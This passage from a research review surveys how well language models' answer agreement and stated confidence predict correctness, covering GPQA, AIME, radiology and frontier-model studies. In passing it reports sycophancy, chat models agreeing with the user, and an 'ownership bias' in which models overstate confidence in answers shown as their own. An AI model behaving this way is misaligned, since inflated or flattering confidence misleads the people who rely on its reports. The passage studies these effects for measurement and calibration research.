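Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured how common they are for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. The data came from 53 students in a graduate computer-science course, who each compared two set-ups on the same questions: GPT-4.1 nano with the larger mini, mini with and without instructions to reason step by step, or mini with the full GPT-4.1. The students drew 50 samples per question at a temperature of 1. Half of the data came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and half from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Because several students often ran the same question, the 5,300 sets of 50 samples covered 394 different questions.

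Agreement had a positive rank correlation with whether the majority answer was right in all twelve combinations of set-up and benchmark. The correlations ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, and from 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA alone:

| Comparison | Model | Mean agreement | Majority right | Rank correlation | Sets with agreement of 0.8 or more | Of those, majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small and medium | nano | 0.76 | 40% | 0.21 | 50% | 50% |
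| | mini | 0.83 | 51% | 0.30 | 67% | 43% |
| Without and with reasoning | mini, direct answer | 0.80 | 52% | 0.26 | 59% | 39% |
| | mini, step by step | 0.79 | 58% | 0.38 | 59% | 28% |
| Medium and large | mini | 0.82 | 52% | 0.35 | 62% | 36% |
| | GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 48% | 0.20 | 77% | 48% |

The full GPT-4.1 gave the most consistent answers, although its majority answers were right slightly less often than mini's. Its agreement was at least 0.8 on 77 per cent of the sets, and selecting only those sets lowered its error rate from 52 to 48 per cent. For mini with step-by-step reasoning, the same selection lowered the error rate from 42 to 28 per cent.

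Step-by-step reasoning raised the accuracy of individual answers on GPQA by about seven points. It was less clear whether it made agreement a better predictor of correctness. The correlation between the two rose from 0.26 to 0.38 on GPQA but only from 0.55 to 0.58 on AIME.

Agreement among repeated answers predicted correctness about as well as stated confidence and P(True) did, but none of the three was a strong predictor. On 50 GPQA questions answered by mini, the rank correlation with whether the majority answer was correct was 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True). These figures are too uncertain to rank the three signals.

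Agreement was more useful for saving computation. Ding simulated a rule that stops sampling once the answers agree enough, which reduced the average number of samples from 50 to 19.8 with the same error rate. Sending questions with low agreement to a larger model worked less well. The majority answer was then right on at most 36 per cent of the GPQA questions, compared with 40 per cent when GPT-4.1 mini answered all of them, because the full GPT-4.1 was no more accurate than mini.

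The students in the audit wrote their own prompts and may have shared code, and nobody recorded which versions of the models they used. Ding therefore repeated the comparison of mini and GPT-4.1 on 48 GPQA questions, using recorded versions from April 2025. Each model's majority answer was right 48 per cent of the time, and GPT-4.1 again agreed with itself more (0.89 against 0.82). Its rank correlation was only slightly lower than mini's (0.35 against 0.41), and the difference could easily be due to chance. The repeat supports the finding that GPT-4.1 agreed with itself more without being more accurate, but it is only weak evidence on whether GPT-4.1's agreement was a worse predictor of correctness.

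Some GPQA questions also seem to have wrong or ambiguous gold labels, so some correct majority answers may have been counted as confident mistakes. The GPT-4.1 models are older and were not specially trained to reason before answering, so the error rates may not apply to current models.

### Why a model repeats a mistake

Because every sample comes from the same model answering the same question, a learned misconception or a rule of thumb that fails on the question is likely to cause the same error in most of the samples. In Ding's data, the right answer to two of the GPQA questions was B, but every student who ran them got C in all 50 samples. On 28 per cent of its GPQA questions, the full GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every student who tested them, with agreement of at least 0.8 and at most 30 per cent of the samples right. Different prompts did not remove these errors.

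In multiple-choice questions, a model's repeated answers can also agree because the model favours certain option positions. Ding tested this by reordering the options of 48 GPQA questions twice at random and drawing 50 samples for each order. Mini's majority answer was the same option in all three orders for only 35 per cent of the questions, and GPT-4.1's for 56 per cent. A model could therefore have high agreement on a question and still change its answer when the options were reordered.

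Both models chose D about 15 or 16 per cent of the time, regardless of which answer was there, compared with 25 per cent for an even spread. Mini's majority answers were correct on 50 per cent of the questions with the options in their original order and 29 per cent after shuffling. GPT-4.1's fell from 46 to 39 per cent. Avoiding D doesn't fully explain the drop, because the correct answers were spread evenly over the four letters in the original order. With only 48 questions, some of the drop may be due to chance.

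Post-training is another likely cause, because a model that has learned to give its best guess may repeat it in every sample, even when that guess is doubtful. Ding's results fit this explanation but don't establish it. A low sampling temperature has a similar effect. Close to zero, all the samples match on nearly every question, so agreement can no longer distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

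Some agreement on wrong answers is expected, because the majority answer is by definition the one that came up most often. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) compared the agreement behind wrong majorities with what this effect alone would produce. For open-weight models, the effect accounted for essentially all of that agreement on both GPQA and AIME.

### Agreement between different models

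One remedy is to ask several models, since they may not share the same misconceptions. If their errors were independent, they would rarely settle on the same wrong answer unless there were few to choose from. But companies train their models on overlapping text with similar methods, so the models' errors are not independent.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, using results for 349 models from one public leaderboard and 71 from another. Pairs of models agreed substantially on their errors, and more so if the models were accurate. Some of this agreement comes from shared origins. When two Llama models, one built on the other, were both wrong, they gave the same answer 97 per cent of the time. But a Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, did so 99.9 per cent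 of the time.

Across 46 GPQA questions, Ding found that GPT-4.1 shared some wrong answers with three Claude models from Anthropic. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, or 67 per cent. The rate expected by chance, given how often each model picks each letter, is 31 per cent. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 the figure was 10 of 14, also clearly above chance. With Claude Opus 4.7 it was 6 of 12, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Each model's repeated answers also typically had high agreement on the shared wrong answers.

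To see how much shared errors weaken a vote, suppose that *n* models vote and that the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. A standard formula from statistics gives the number of independent votes that would make the average vote equally reliable:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten models with a correlation of 0.3 count as about 2.7 independent votes (10/3.7). *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) makes the same point about language models that judge which of two responses is better. In its example, eight of ten judges prefer response A, but three of the eight share a blind spot. Among the panels it tested, those that mixed leading commercial models with open-weight ones gave the most independent information and the most accurate majority votes.

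High agreement can also make models look like more reliable annotators than they are. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) had three models classify why students went wrong in 100 items from mathematics tutoring dialogues. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.76 to 0.78 between pairs of models but only 0.52 to 0.60 between each model and the human consensus. The two human raters' kappa was only about 0.59 before they settled their differences, so some of the gap may be because the items are hard to classify.

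A majority vote among models can also be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put multiple-choice questions to 15 models. The majority answer was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best model. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent. The paper attributes the vote's lower accuracy to shared errors. Models that got the same question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. Shared errors may be only part of the explanation, since adding weaker models to a vote can make it less accurate than the best model even when their errors are independent. A user also has to know which model is best before using it alone.

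The evidence for cross-model agreement is better when the models come from different families and all of them must agree. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four such models unanimously gave a wrong answer to 6 of 198 GPQA questions and to none of 530 mathematics problems. The six GPQA cases are 3 per cent of all the questions, so the error rate among unanimous answers is higher. The paper treats four of the six as real errors and traces each to a convention or assumption that all the models shared. In one, every model reported an enthalpy of 1,900 kilojoules per mole, while the reference answer expressed it per gram. Only an outside check could have caught these errors, because the models all agreed.

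### Confident errors in radiology

Confident mistakes are especially dangerous in medicine. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 34 open-weight models on 200 text-only, multiple-choice radiology questions. Before the test, a radiologist marked answer options as high-risk if they could lead to serious harm or delay when a clinician acted on them, and as unsafe if they directly supported an unsafe diagnosis or recommendation.

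Their confidence measure is based on entropy. For most models, Wind and colleagues drew 20 samples per question and computed the share *p*ₐ of each option *a*, counting unreadable answers as one more option. With *m* real options,

confidence = 1 − (−Σₐ pₐ log pₐ) / log(m + 1)

The confidence is 1 if all the samples match and 0 if they are spread evenly. They call an answer dangerously overconfident if it is wrong, the chosen option is high-risk or unsafe, and the confidence is at least 0.80. This threshold is stricter than Ding's. With four options, 18 samples for one answer and 2 for another give a confidence of 0.798, so at least 19 of the 20 samples must agree.

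Each model answered the questions under six conditions. The figures below are percentages of the questions, averaged over the models:

| What the model received | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Dangerous overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question only | 73.5 | 12.0 | 8.0 |
| A clinician's explanation | 94.1 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| The explanation plus a distracting sentence | 92.5 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Text from a single search | 76.0 | 9.6 | 5.7 |
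| A report from a multi-step search | 78.1 | 10.3 | 8.0 |
| As much retrieved text as the model could take | 74.0 | 10.6 | 6.0 |

When the models saw only the question, roughly two-thirds of the high-risk errors came with high confidence. Average confidence was 94.9 per cent for correct answers and 87.8 per cent for high-risk errors, so it would be hard to set a threshold that separates them.

The report from the multi-step search made the models more accurate than the text from a single search did, but it also made dangerous overconfidence more common, possibly because every sample drew on the same report. A misleading passage would then have pushed them all towards the same wrong option. The clinician's explanation reduced both kinds of error most, but the clinician knew the right answer, so this result shows the best that good evidence could do, not what a realistic system would achieve.

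Taking the majority of repeated samples helped little, changing accuracy and high-risk errors by less than one percentage point for eight models. Wind and colleagues also had four groups of three models vote, and on average the groups did slightly worse than their best member. All three models in a group chose the same wrong option on 5.9 per cent of the questions when they saw only the question, and on 6.5 per cent when they also saw text from a single search. With that text, the group of the largest models was wrong on 13 per cent of the questions, and its members were unanimous in about two-thirds of those cases.

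Many of the errors fell on the same few questions. On 15 of the 200 questions, more than half of the 34 models made a high-risk error when they saw only the question, and all 34 got the worst one wrong. The exact rates depend on who judges the risk, as a second radiologist gave the same high-risk label as the first on only 60 per cent of the answer options. The study covers only multiple-choice questions without images, so the rates may not apply to written reports or scans.

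### Is it just clustering?

In a position paper at ICML 2026, *Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering*, Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) argue that most confidence methods for language models are bound to miss errors like these. Clustering algorithms sort data into groups without labels, so they can show that the groups are well separated but not that the groups correspond to anything real. Semantic entropy sorts answers in the same way, so on this view it measures how stable the answers are, and researchers then mistake stability for truth. Chen and colleagues' conference slides give the example of a model that wrongly names Sydney as the capital of Australia every time and so has an entropy of 0.

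The paper extends the argument to P(True), which scores a single answer. When a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters checked its answers, its activations for high and low P(True) formed separate groups. This separation doesn't show that P(True) is unrelated to whether an answer is correct, because a good detector of wrong answers would also separate the activations into groups.

Chen and colleagues also report that the methods differ in which questions they rate as uncertain. They took the 10 per cent of questions that each method rated most uncertain, then compared two methods by dividing the number of questions in both sets by the number in either set. The result was 0.08 for semantic entropy and P(True), while random choices would give about 0.05. The methods therefore can't all accurately measure one underlying uncertainty, though each could still detect different errors.

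One objection is that a confidence score should reflect what the model believes, even if the belief is false. Chen and colleagues reply that a score is only useful for safety if it separates right answers from wrong ones, and that researchers already test scores against correctness. This reply is sound, but it weakens their own case, because agreement predicts right answers well in some of these tests even though it is computed without correctness labels.

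In Matta and colleagues' experiment, agreement among sampled answers separated right from wrong answers far better than stated confidence or P(True). Ni and colleagues tested two Qwen2.5 models and one Llama 3 model on factual questions and found that agreement predicted correctness best among the methods that need no training, although the models were generally overconfident. On GPQA, Ding found weak correlations between agreement and correctness for GPT-4.1, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a correlation of 0.74 over 48 questions. Its majority answers were wrong 20 per cent of the time when agreement was high, compared with 37 per cent overall. Consistent answers are often, though not always, correct, probably because a model that knows an answer tends to repeat it, while guesses can vary.

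Chen and colleagues answer that high average scores come mostly from easy cases, in which the model has low confidence in its wrong answers, and can hide the confident errors that matter most. This is their strongest point, and the GPQA and radiology results support it. Taking more samples won't solve the problem. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) found that agreement was the best overall of the existing methods it tested, but that even 100 samples per question gave worse calibration than the paper's own method did with 10 calls to the model. That method averages agreement with a second score, which is lower when the model also accepts rival answers that contradict its own. For example, a model that repeatedly names Sydney as Australia's capital, but also accepts Canberra when asked about it, would get a lower confidence score.

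The position paper recommends training confidence estimators on correctness labels, although trained estimators can also end up tracking agreement. It also proposes a stricter test, which sets the threshold so that fewer than one right answer in a thousand is wrongly flagged and then reports the share of errors still caught. This would show how a method handles confident errors, but measuring such a low false-alarm rate takes several thousand right answers. Wind and colleagues had only 200 questions, and Ding's checks on the Claude models used only 48.

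## Confidence that a model states

Anyone can ask a model how sure it is, even through commercial services that don't return token probabilities. The reply takes only a few extra tokens, while drawing many samples multiplies the computation for each question. These advantages make stated confidence a popular score for commercial models.

### Ways of asking

The simplest way to get a model to state its confidence is to ask for a number. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asks for a whole number from 0 to 100, in a prompt that defines 50 as a coin flip and 25 as a random guess among four options. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) instead offers seven phrases, from "very low" to "very high", and converts them to equally spaced numbers between 0 and 1, so "high" counts as 0.83. Because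 the researchers choose the conversion, the answers a model rates "high" may not be right 83 per cent of the time.

A model can also reveal its confidence by choosing whether to answer. Ghosh and colleagues told models that a right answer would score 1 point, a wrong answer would lose 2 and a pass would score 0. If *p* is the chance that the answer is right, answering scores *p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 2 points on average, which is positive only if *p* is above two-thirds. A model that maximizes its expected score therefore passes when its confidence is below two-thirds. It would answer at a confidence of either 0.70 or 0.99, so its choice doesn't show which it has.

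Three papers shaped later work on stated confidence. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) showed that a language model could learn to state probabilities that tracked its accuracy. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that, for models tuned on human feedback, stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that stated confidence was often too high, possibly because models imitate how people express certainty. More capable models tended to be better calibrated.

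In every format, the model generates its stated confidence as text, producing "95" the same way it produces any other word. The number is not copied from the probability of the answer or from the model's record on similar questions. It can therefore depend on anything that affects the text, including the wording of the request and the numbers that people tend to write in such sentences.

### Three formats on the same questions

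Ghosh and colleagues tested whether the three formats measure the same thing. Before running the experiments, they pre-registered five hypotheses and the rules for judging them. Five small Qwen2.5 models answered 500 questions from each of six sets: famous and obscure entities from PopQA, factual questions from SimpleQA, school arithmetic from GSM8K, and easier and harder problems from MATH.

The first hypothesis was that the rank correlation between any two formats would be at least 0.60. All three correlations were lower: 0.13 between percentages and labels, 0.25 between labels and the choice to answer or pass, and −0.07 between percentages and that choice. Of the 15,000 percentages, 13,121 were 90 or higher, but in 27 per cent of these cases the same model passed when it could have answered for points. If 90 per cent confidence were accurate, answering would have earned 0.7 points on average,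 so passing contradicts the stated percentage.

The formats may be more closely related than these correlations suggest. Seven in eight percentages lie between 90 and 100, so tiny differences decide their ranks, which would weaken their correlation with any other measure. A choice with two outcomes also can't match a finer scale perfectly. The templates asked for three different kinds of response, although Ghosh and colleagues call them "slightly different". The result is good evidence that a threshold chosen for one format won't work for another, but weaker evidence that small changes in wording alter the stated confidence unpredictably.

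They also compared stated confidence with a probe and with agreement among ten sampled answers per question. The comparison used the 842 test questions for which all three measures had a value. The models answered 28 per cent of these questions correctly.

| Signal | ECE, ten bins (lower is better) | Resolution (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
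| Probe | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Sampled agreement | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence had about half the ECE of sampled agreement but also half the resolution. A constant forecast of 28 per cent would have had a Brier score of 0.202. Stated confidence improved on that score by 15 per cent, and sampled agreement improved on it by 28 per cent.

The stated confidence in this table is a recalibrated score. Ghosh and colleagues converted the models' five labels to fixed probabilities, then recalibrated these separately for each pairing of model and question set. The low ECE therefore mostly reflects the recalibration. If the models had given 90 per cent to all 842 questions, the ECE would have been 0.62. In nine of the ten pairings that had all three signals, the recalibrated score never rose above 0.5, so it stayed close to the share of right answers and did poorly at separating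 right answers from wrong ones.

Recalibrating separately for each pairing may even make the labels look more informative than they are, because pooling easy and hard sets then produces some resolution even if the labels carry no information about individual questions.

The other four hypotheses did little better than the first. Ghosh and colleagues had predicted that sampled agreement would be the best calibrated signal and stated confidence the worst, but on the full test data the three ECEs were too close to tell apart (0.043 for agreement, 0.037 for the probe and 0.036 for stated confidence). Features of the question, such as its length or whether it contained a year, did not explain where stated confidence and agreement diverged. A planned comparison of the 7-billion-parameter model before and after post-training failed because the earlier version used almost only two of the five labels.

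The last hypothesis, about probes, had partial support. In a follow-up designed after the first results, probes could predict disagreement among samples earlier in the network for factual questions (7 per cent of the way through, on average) than for mathematics (28 per cent). But in nine of the eleven factual cases, a classifier given only the words of the question did as well as the early probe, and the signal appeared no earlier in larger models. All the models belong to one family, and larger or newer models might use the formats more consistently.

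### An internal judgement of the answer

The number is ordinary text, but it isn't arbitrary. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) traced how Google's Gemma 3 27B arrives at its rating. They showed the model trivia questions with its own earlier answers and asked it to pick a confidence label. In a language model, the activations at each token can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones. If the activations at the line break just after the answer already determine the rating, the model must have evaluated the answer before it reached the request for a rating.

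The researchers subtracted the average activations for low-confidence answers from the average for high-confidence answers to get a direction in the model's activation space. Adding this direction at the line break raised the stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered the confidence. The same change one token later had no effect. At the end of the prompt, just before the model writes its rating, the change worked again, but only in later layers. This order suggests that the evaluation forms at the line break and is then passed to the end of the prompt, where the model uses it to write the rating.

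A direction found this way might carry information about the answer's content instead of confidence. To check, Kumaran and colleagues replaced the activations at the line break of a high-confidence question with those from a low-confidence one. The stated confidence fell, though the text of the question and answer stayed the same. Swapping activations between two high-confidence questions did not lower the stated confidence.

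They also prevented the end of the prompt from drawing directly on the question and answer. This changed the rating in about 10 per cent of cases, no more than a control did. Cutting the link between the end of the prompt and the line break changed the rating in about 21 per cent of cases, but only with a short prompt. With a longer prompt, the information probably reached the end through the tokens in between. None of the interventions controlled the rating completely, so other routes may contribute. The line break position also mattered in a Qwen model and in Magistral Small, which reasons before answering.

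The stored evaluation differs from token probability. Six measures based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens together explained 10 per cent of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38 per cent. Kumaran and colleagues describe the stored evaluation as a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. However, stated confidence predicted correctness slightly less well than the average token log-probability, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

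### Predicting whether a model will stand by an answer

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested what a model's stated confidence predicts best. The experiment is modeled on studies in which animals choose an option and later decide whether to wait for the reward. A language model first answers a question. In a second call, it sees the question and its answer and states its confidence, either as one of ten labels or as a percentage. In a third call, it either commits to the answer, which would then go to a fictitious user, or abstains. The first two prompts don't mention abstaining.

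Each confidence score gets two AUROCs on the same questions, one for predicting whether the answer is right and one for predicting whether the model will commit to it. Kumaran calls the difference the decision–truth gap:

gap = AUROC for the decision − AUROC for correctness

In the main tests, GPT-4o, Gemma 3, Gemma 4 and a Qwen 3 model answered multiple-choice questions from SimpleQA and MMLU-Pro without reasoning first. This gives eight pairings of model and dataset. The token probability is the probability of the chosen option, after temperature scaling fitted on other questions.

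| Signal | AUROC for correctness | Decision–truth gap | Median gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.62 to 0.80 | −0.06 to +0.14 | +0.02 |
| Stated confidence, labels | 0.53 to 0.65 | +0.05 to +0.26 | +0.13 |
| Stated confidence, percentages | 0.51 to 0.68 | −0.05 to +0.25 | +0.20 |

The last median leaves out Gemma 4 on MMLU-Pro, where the model stated 100 per cent confidence for more than 98 per cent of its answers. Token probability predicted decisions and correctness about equally well, while stated confidence was clearly better at predicting decisions than correctness. An earlier study with a similar design, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), also found that stated confidence helped predict abstention in four models, although it separated right from wrong answers less well than token probabilities did.

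The gap also appeared in four models that reason before answering, including Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2. It was positive in 15 of 16 pairings of model and dataset, with a median of 0.16. In these models, however, stated confidence had a higher AUROC for correctness than token probability in four of the seven pairings where both were available. After reasoning, these models give their chosen option a probability close to 1 on many questions, so token probability does little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

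Stated confidence may predict whether a model abstains better than it predicts whether an answer is correct, but this alone doesn't show that it reflects anything besides an estimate of correctness. Suppose a model states a perfectly calibrated estimate and abstains whenever it is below 0.5. The estimate then predicts every decision to answer or abstain, with an AUROC of 1. It predicts correctness less well because, for example, three in ten of the answers at 0.7 are wrong.

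Kumaran tested this explanation by removing from stated confidence the part that a straight-line fit could predict from token probability. If stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, and token probability captured most of the evidence about correctness, the remainder should predict nothing. For the labels, the remainder predicted decisions with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median for correctness was 0.49, no better than guessing. When Kumaran instead removed from token probability the part that stated confidence could predict, the remainder predicted decisions about equally well, with a median of 0.63, and also predicted correctness, with a median of 0.69.

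Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mainly reflects readiness to commit to an answer. The results also fit a simpler account, in which the model has a poor estimate of its chance of being right, states that estimate and acts on it. Errors in the estimate would then affect both the stated number and the decision, and the remainder would consist largely of those errors. Kumaran accepts that an estimate can count as confidence even if it matches the truth poorly, so the two readings are closer than the paper's title suggests. On either reading, a model that states a high number will probably stand by its answer, but the number is much weaker evidence that the answer is right.

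Some of the link between stated confidence and the model's decision may also come from the set-up. Both requests showed the model its earlier answer and asked it to judge that answer, while the token probability was measured when it first answered. The standard request for a decision also warned that some questions had no correct option and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". Without this warning, the model abstained less often, but the pattern remained.

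The next part of the experiment used probes to study the internal state behind the stated confidence in the 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4. A probe on the activations just after the answer predicted with an AUROC of 0.94 whether the model would later abstain, though the prompt had not yet mentioned abstaining. A second probe at the same position predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66. At the end of the question, before the answer, the AUROC for abstention was 0.68, so most of this signal appeared only once the model had an answer to evaluate.

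To test whether the state affects the decision, Kumaran averaged the model's activations for the 100 answers with the highest stated confidence and subtracted the average for the 100 with the lowest. This gave a direction for stated confidence, and the same method gave one for token probability. Kumaran removed the part that each direction shared with the other, then added what was left to the model's activations as it chose between committing and abstaining. On 200 other questions, pushing Gemma 4 towards low stated confidence made it abstain more often. Pushing it towards high stated confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because it abstained on only about 15 per cent of questions to begin with.

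This shows that something specific to stated confidence can change the decision. Token probability may also play a role, because steering along its direction changed the abstention rate too. The steering result also comes from only one model. In Gemma 3, the two directions were too similar (a cosine of about 0.80, where 1 means identical) for Kumaran to usefully separate them.

### Answers presented as the model's own

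If stated confidence reflects a model's readiness to stand by an answer, it may depend on whether the answer appears to be the model's own. A chat model's input is divided into turns, each marked as the user's or the assistant's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the same answer either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had given it, or in the user's turn along with the question. They then asked the model for its confidence in the answer.

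On MMLU's multiple-choice exam questions, they did this for all four options, so most of the answers attributed to the model were wrong, and many were probably ones it would not have chosen. The six open-weight models were a smaller and a larger version of each of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The table shows how many percentage points higher the average confidence was when the answer appeared as the model's own.

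| Questions | P(True) | Percentage | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple choice | 15.8 | 18.1 | 26.8 |
| MMLU, without options | 7.5 | 16.5 | 19.6 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 19.5 | 10.1 | 13.5 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 9.4 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| MMLU, GPT-5.2 only | 7.6 | 11.2 | 22.2 |

The paper's abstract reports up to 26 per cent more confidence, which corresponds to the average increase for labels on MMLU across six models. Increases for individual models on MMLU ranged from 1.5 points for the larger Llama model's percentages to 46 points for the larger Qwen3 model's labels.

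Confidence was too high in both conditions. Confidence in the four options should add up to 100 per cent, but depending on the method, the average total ranged from 135 to 243 per cent for answers in the user's turn and from 198 to 315 per cent for answers in the assistant's turn.

The remedy is to move the model's answer into the user's turn before asking the model for its confidence. On MMLU, this lowered the ECE by an average of 0.10 for P(True), 0.18 for percentages and 0.26 for labels. For GPT-5.2, the reductions were 0.08, 0.09 and 0.11. A developer can do this with any chat model, without training it or seeing its activations.

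It is less clear that the remedy helps tell right answers from wrong ones. Lowering every confidence score improves the ECE of an overconfident model, especially when three-quarters of the answers it judges are wrong. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report ECE, Brier scores and average confidence, but none of these separately measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, and in their plots the scores for right and wrong answers mostly overlap. A developer with labelled answers could get much of the same benefit by recalibrating the scores.

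The cause is also uncertain. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues attribute the effect to an "ownership bias", in which a model trusts an answer because the answer appears to be its own. But the wording changed together with the turn, from "your answer" to "the answer", which could account for part of the difference. They also take the results as evidence against sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to agree with the user. Their user only supplies the answer with the question, though, and never claims to believe it. A user who wrote "I'm sure it's B" might raise the model's confidence instead.

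### Results for frontier models

Most of the models discussed so far are small or no longer among the most capable. ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The newest were Claude Opus 4.6 and the Gemini 3.1 models. Their 200 multiple-choice questions are private, so the models can't have seen them in training. A quarter of the questions are puzzles about moving objects, and a quarter are calculations in which one slip gives a plausible wrong answer. Another quarter ask for a specific word from a well-known book, such as the fifth word of a chapter. The rest are practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day.

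Each model answered every question three times, giving a probability with each answer. Responses without a usable answer counted as a random guess at 25 per cent. The table shows selected results. Its last column, calculated from the published averages, gives the relative improvement in Brier score over always forecasting the model's own accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Improvement on a constant forecast |
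|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.28 |
| One human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning effort | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.35 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.149 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.13 |
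| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | −0.48 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tie on the Brier score, but Gemini's score is partly due to answering more questions correctly. Claude's stated confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones better than Gemini's does. The volunteer's stated confidence did this better than either model's, but the volunteer was one person with internet access and a minute per question, so the result is weak evidence about people in general.

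ffrench-Constant and colleagues compare every model with a Brier score of 0.1875, which a random guesser who always states 25 per cent would get. Five of the 15 models scored worse. This baseline is hard to interpret for a model that is right two-thirds of the time. Claude Opus 4.1 scored slightly worse than 0.1875, yet it beat a constant forecast at its own accuracy, so its confidence carried some information. The confidence of Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no such improvement, and a constant would have served much better than that of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Nearly all of Flash-Lite's confidences were either close to 25 or between 80 and 100.

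Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same generation, and Claude models improved from one release to the next, but Flash-Lite did poorly despite its recent release. GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high, but scores at low effort varied by about 0.016 between runs, so the benefit of more reasoning is uncertain. Some OpenAI and Google models refused to quote from copyrighted books. The scoring rule counted each refusal as a guess at 25 per cent, so these models' results partly reflect a policy on copyright.

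On the unknowable questions, models usually stated about 25 per cent confidence but were right far more often than that. The answer options may have contained clues, since an educated guess about the colour of a kiosk can beat a random one. The stated confidence was too low, but it does show that many of these models lower their confidence when a question asks for something they could not have learned.

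A small study of newer models found much worse results on a task where the obvious clue misleads. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models three short answers to an exam question about happiness. The models had to match each answer to its writer, a 17-year-old man, a 28-year-old woman or a 45-year-old man, and state a confidence. The teenager had written the most formal answer and the oldest writer the most casual. Lee ran 1,081 sessions in July 2026, some with extra context. The accuracy and confidence figures below come from the sessions without extra context. The correlations come from all four versions of the matching task that asked for a single confidence.

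| Model | Right matches | Mean stated confidence | Correlation of confidence with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | +0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | −0.02 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | +0.02 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 stated almost the same confidence, but Gemini was right three times as often. Claude Fable 5, the most accurate model, was among the least confident. Within each model, confidence was at best weakly related to whether a match was right, and three models were more confident when wrong.

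Average stated confidence differs much more between models than confidence varies within most of them. This supports the conclusion that a confidence of 87 per cent from one model can mean something quite different from 87 per cent from another. Lee goes further, concluding that stated confidence predicts which model produced it far more reliably than whether the answer is right. But Lee did not test how well one could identify a model from its confidence, and nobody could tell Gemini from DeepSeek that way.

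The correlations call for even more caution, because the thousands of responses concern only three texts. If a model is always surest about the hockey fan's answer and usually attributes it to the teenager, that alone can make the correlation negative. Lee chose the texts because they contradict the stereotype that formal writing comes from older people. A model that relies on this stereotype will be wrong on such texts when the clue seems strongest. On ordinary texts, relying on it might make the model's confidence a useful guide to whether its answer is correct.

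In another version of the task, Lee asked for a probability for each of the three writers instead of a single confidence. DeepSeek's probabilities had an average entropy of 1.11 bits, out of a maximum of 1.58, so the writer it rated most likely can't have received more than about 73 per cent on average. For GPT-4o the limit is about 62 per cent. Both are well below the 88 and 86 per cent that the models stated for a single choice, so having to divide 100 per cent among the candidates seems to reduce overconfidence, though it did not remove it. DeepSeek's top choice was right 18 per cent of the time, and the model gave the true writer an average probability of 25 per cent, less than the 33 per cent from an even split.

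## How training changes confidence

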